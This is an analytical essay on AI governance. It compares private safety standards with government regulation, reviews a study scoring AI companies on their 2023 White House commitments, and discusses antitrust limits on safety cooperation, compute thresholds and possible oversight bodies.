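In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue that private standards bodies should write most of the rules for AI, though they admit this would not be ideal. An ideal system would be expert, democratic, quick to adapt and cheap to enforce, but these aims conflict because public accountability, for example, takes time. The economist Harold Demsetz called it a "nirvana" fallacy to reject a workable arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable one. Mueller and Yoo therefore compare private standards mainly with government regulation as it works in practice.

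Mueller and Yoo first argue that private standards can compete. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the main way of connecting devices to local networks, but users preferred Wi-Fi for its range and speed. If a regulator had required one design, companies would have had to keep using it until the regulator changed the rule. A performance standard would give companies more freedom, but Mueller and Yoo doubt that regulators can define measurable results for AI as they can for air pollution.

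They also think governments will always know less than the industry. Private employers have offered new AI PhDs as much as $800,000, which few agencies could match. Regulators can also be slow to notice changes. European officials spent more than a year drafting the AI Act assuming that each system would have a single purpose, and lawmakers had to overhaul the draft after ChatGPT appeared.

The comparison with Wi-Fi is weak in one respect, because an AI developer may lose no customers by skipping a safety test, whereas a laptop maker will lose customers if it ignores Wi-Fi. Mueller and Yoo concede that some standards impose costs without any immediate benefit to the company. They expect other pressures, such as lawsuits, bad publicity and the threat of regulation, to make up for the missing benefit. A company can also cite its compliance with a widely accepted standard in court as evidence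 that it took reasonable care.

Their doubt about measurable results applies to private standards too. If a regulator cannot define how safe a model must be, a private committee will have much the same difficulty. The committee could correct a mistake sooner, but it would still have to choose a threshold.

### Why experience should come first

Mueller and Yoo's best historical evidence for waiting comes from the early internet. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, engineers had two rival sets of rules for linking computer networks. ISO had planned one of them, OSI, in advance and with the backing of many governments, but it proved too complex to be practical. The set that prevailed came from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which judged proposals by their working versions, a method its members called "rough consensus and running code".

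On this view, early adopters of AI safety measures supply the running code. Mueller and Yoo warn that a premature standard may give only an illusion of safety. They quote NIST's warning that a standard written ahead of the science might be "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent".

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) describes in-house methods and terms as common in a new field, but supports a move towards shared ones. Well-tested risk management standards from older industries, such as aviation and medical devices, could help. Existing AI standards are less useful for frontier models because they were written for earlier kinds of AI and are updated less regularly than companies' safety frameworks.

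One objection is that people may get hurt while companies experiment. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge this but think a bad standard is the greater danger. Their view is easier to accept for computer networks, where a failed experiment mostly wastes money, than for an AI model that could help someone make a weapon. ISO compromised on collaborative robots by publishing provisional force limits and improving them later. A committee could do the same for the parts of AI safety it can already measure, such as whether a test environment is cut off from the internet.

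Outsiders also learn little from early use unless companies publish what they find, and AI developers have much the same reasons to withhold bad results as Cheit's gas appliance makers.

### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, measured how well companies had kept eight voluntary commitments. Fifteen companies made the commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting models' limitations.

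The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. For example, one indicator asked whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers scored every company separately, giving a source and a quotation for each decision, and the whole team settled disagreements. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. A company's score was

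score = indicators met ÷ 30

The average was 53 per cent. The table shows the six highest scores, along with Cohere's and the lowest.

| Company | Indicators met | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon | 20 | 67% |
| Meta | 20 | 67% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 met none of the three indicators, and only Anthropic said it had an insider threat programme. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The lower figure fits the company scores, since three companies met two indicators each and the other two can have met only one each, for a total of eight out of a possible 48.

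A low score means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, which does not prove that the company broke it. Companies have good reasons to keep some security details secret, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. Some of the companies with no points for protecting weights also did little model development of their own.

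Other parts of the scoring were generous. Companies that made no audio or image models still got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, which raised the average for that commitment to 92 per cent. Commitments with more indicators also count for more in the overall score. Public reporting has seven indicators and model weight security has three, so a company could do nothing to protect its model weights and still score 90 per cent.

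The two researchers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 decisions, largely because the commitments were vague. Companies could presumably exploit the same vagueness. It is unclear, for instance, what a company must do to keep a promise to work on "advancing privacy".

The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better. They recommend that future commitments be specific, apply only to companies where they make sense, and require proof, such as a public report after six months.

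### Whether promises last, and whether they delay laws

A study of a single point in time cannot show whether companies keep their promises under competitive pressure. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, citing its competitors, but kept the safeguards it had already built. Critics can fairly point out that keeping an existing safeguard is much less burdensome than stopping work on a new model.

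Critics also fear that voluntary measures give governments an excuse to do nothing. Table saw makers could point to their own standard for blade guards, UL 987, when they opposed a federal rule on brakes. The companies that signed the 2023 AI commitments intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues took effect. Three years later, the White House collected another set of voluntary promises, and Mondaq still considered federal regulation unlikely.

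This sequence fits the critics' argument but is weak evidence for it. President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax and wants the United States to beat China, so he would probably have opposed regulation anyway. Early action has also helped bring about some laws, since the EU, California and New York based their rules on the companies' own safety frameworks. The early promises may have made this legislation easier to pass while limiting how much it required.

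### The charge of self-serving rules

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, accused American developers of forming a "cartel". He also criticised Dario Amodei's request to relax competition law so that developers could discuss safety, objecting to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". According to *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026), he expects solutions to come from the public and government, in consultation with industry.

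Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, which enforces American competition law, made a similar complaint. He said companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption from competition law wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He warned that such requests could look like "moat digging". Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

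A safety rule can protect large companies even if nobody intends it to. If a required set of tests costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer with sales of $10 billion, but 10 per cent for one with sales of $100 million. The tests may still be worth having if the small developer's model is just as dangerous, but the large developer has less reason to look for cheaper tests that work equally well.

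Mueller and Yoo agree that a large company may try to shape a standard to raise its competitors' costs, but they reply that chip makers, cloud companies, model developers and application developers want different things and can limit each other's influence. They also say that government rule-making has the same problem. In one study they mention, industry groups had 170 times as many informal communications with the US environmental regulator as public interest groups did.

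One proposal would require agreement within each group of participants instead of across the whole committee. Otherwise, if consumer and other civil society groups held 15 per cent of the seats, a committee could declare a consensus even if most of those groups objected. The safeguard would add little protection at first in the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, because all three founders develop frontier models and so would belong to the same group.

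Cohere has a commercial interest in the argument, because distrust of American developers is good for its business. It sells models that governments and businesses can run on their own systems without depending on a foreign supplier, according to Observer's *Inside Cohere's $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026). In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic had to take them offline for everyone until the end of the month. Cohere reported a "huge number" of enquiries. Cohere's commercial interest doesn't settle whether Gomez is right about who writes the rules.

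The market still looks open. In August 2026, Ferguson called competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Smaller companies therefore still have a chance to compete, which makes the effect of any new rule on them more important.

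### When competitors agree on safety

Competition law restricts what rival companies may agree to do. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has a similar purpose. These laws are mainly meant to stop competitors from fixing prices, limiting output or keeping others out. An agreement to delay new AI models could resemble a limit on output, even if the companies made it for safety reasons.

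How serious the problem is depends on what the companies agree to do.

| Agreement | Possible harm to competition |
|---|---|
| Share information about security flaws and attacks | Little, unless the companies also share business plans |
| Use the same safety test | Smaller companies may be unable to afford it |
| Slow development or delay releases together | Customers wait longer for better products |

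Amodei wanted the US government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, saw no need for one. OpenAI had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Several competition experts also thought existing law allowed companies to cooperate against catastrophic risks. They pointed to an earlier statement by US authorities that companies may share cybersecurity information.

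Both sides may be right, because they are partly discussing different agreements. Existing law seems to leave room for talks about security flaws, but a joint slowdown is much riskier for the companies. A waiver that covered only conversations might not protect a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a slowdown. This request is far larger than Amodei's wording suggests and deserves more suspicion.

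In Europe, Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, separates cooperation on safety from agreements meant to limit output or protect established companies. He thinks competitors could discuss common safety standards if they planned the talks carefully and did not make it harder for other companies to enter the market or grow. Coordinating the pace of development could break Article 101, particularly if it held back innovation or put new companies at a disadvantage.

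Huijts also sees a gap in the AI Act, which generally does not cover models used only for internal research or tests before a model goes on sale. The incidents of July 2026 happened during testing. Cooperation between developers could therefore be most useful in the research and testing that the Act does not cover.

### Metrics that outlast their usefulness

Critics of early rules also worry about lock-in. Mueller and Yoo cite thresholds for training computation, like the one in the EU's AI Act. A California bill, SB 1047, would have set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less training computation. Some analysts dispute R1's reported training cost. Even so, training thresholds do not count the computation a model does when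 it answers a question, which developers can increase to improve the model.

Mueller and Yoo offer this as an argument against legislation, but a voluntary measure can cause the same problem. If developers, auditors and customers all rely on one test, a company that does well on it has a reason to resist a better one. UL's old chimney standard became hard to improve partly because so many chimneys already met it.

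How much damage a metric does depends on how people use it. A computation threshold works reasonably well for deciding which developers must test their models, since setting it too low mainly leads to some unnecessary testing, but it would be a poor way to decide that a model is safe. A committee can also give a metric an expiry date, so that keeping it requires a new decision.

### A regulator in the background

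A third position, between trusting companies and writing detailed laws, is that voluntary measures may work if a regulator is ready to step in when they fail. Mueller and Yoo rely heavily on this idea. They want government to keep watching the industry and occasionally consider whether to intervene, because companies that fear a stricter rule have a reason to adopt good standards themselves. They cite supporting research by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett.

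The earlier cases partly support this. US airlines planned their joint purchase of terrain warning systems after the FAA told them to expect a mandate. The gas heater industry tightened its standard under threat of regulation but still left out the oxygen sensor the regulator most wanted. A threat seems to work best when the regulator has said exactly what it will require.

Public attention can also have some effect. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 among those that published safety frameworks around the time of the AI Action Summit in February 2025. A summit gives companies a deadline for publishing a framework, but it cannot make them follow it afterwards.

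Mueller and Yoo favour private standards partly because the current American government is hostile to regulatory agencies and unlikely to expand them. But that hostility also makes the threat of federal regulation less believable, which is a difficulty for their position. For now, American developers have more to fear from state laws, European law and the courts.

### An industry body or a public agency

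People who want a regulator in the background still disagree about who should test models day to day. Demis Hassabis favours an industry-funded organisation like FINRA, which could change its tests without the procedures that slow down an agency.

Others prefer a public body. The British parliamentary committee that wanted a statutory basis for AISI also called for an independent body to oversee AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers have studied the FAA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as possible models. A public agency does not need the consent of the companies it regulates. The FAA, for example, could require terrain warning systems on small aircraft whose owners had shown little interest in buying them, which an association of airlines could not have done.

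The FAA's record also supports some of Mueller and Yoo's doubts about agencies. The FAA left the performance requirements for the first warning system unchanged for more than 15 years. An AI agency would have to move faster than that to be useful, so it would need the power to update its tests quickly and enough money to employ people who understand them.

The two models are more alike than they appear in the argument, because FINRA works under a federal agency. An AI body could likewise run the tests while a public agency approved its rules and decided what happened to a developer that failed. The plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic does not currently give a public agency that role.

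Liability could pressure developers under either model. Nuclear liability laws often make the plant's operator responsible for an accident, limit how much it must pay, and require insurance or a government guarantee. If AI developers had to carry similar insurance, insurers would have a financial reason to check the developers' safeguards. But insurers would need to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and a low limit on payments would leave victims or taxpayers to cover the remaining losses.
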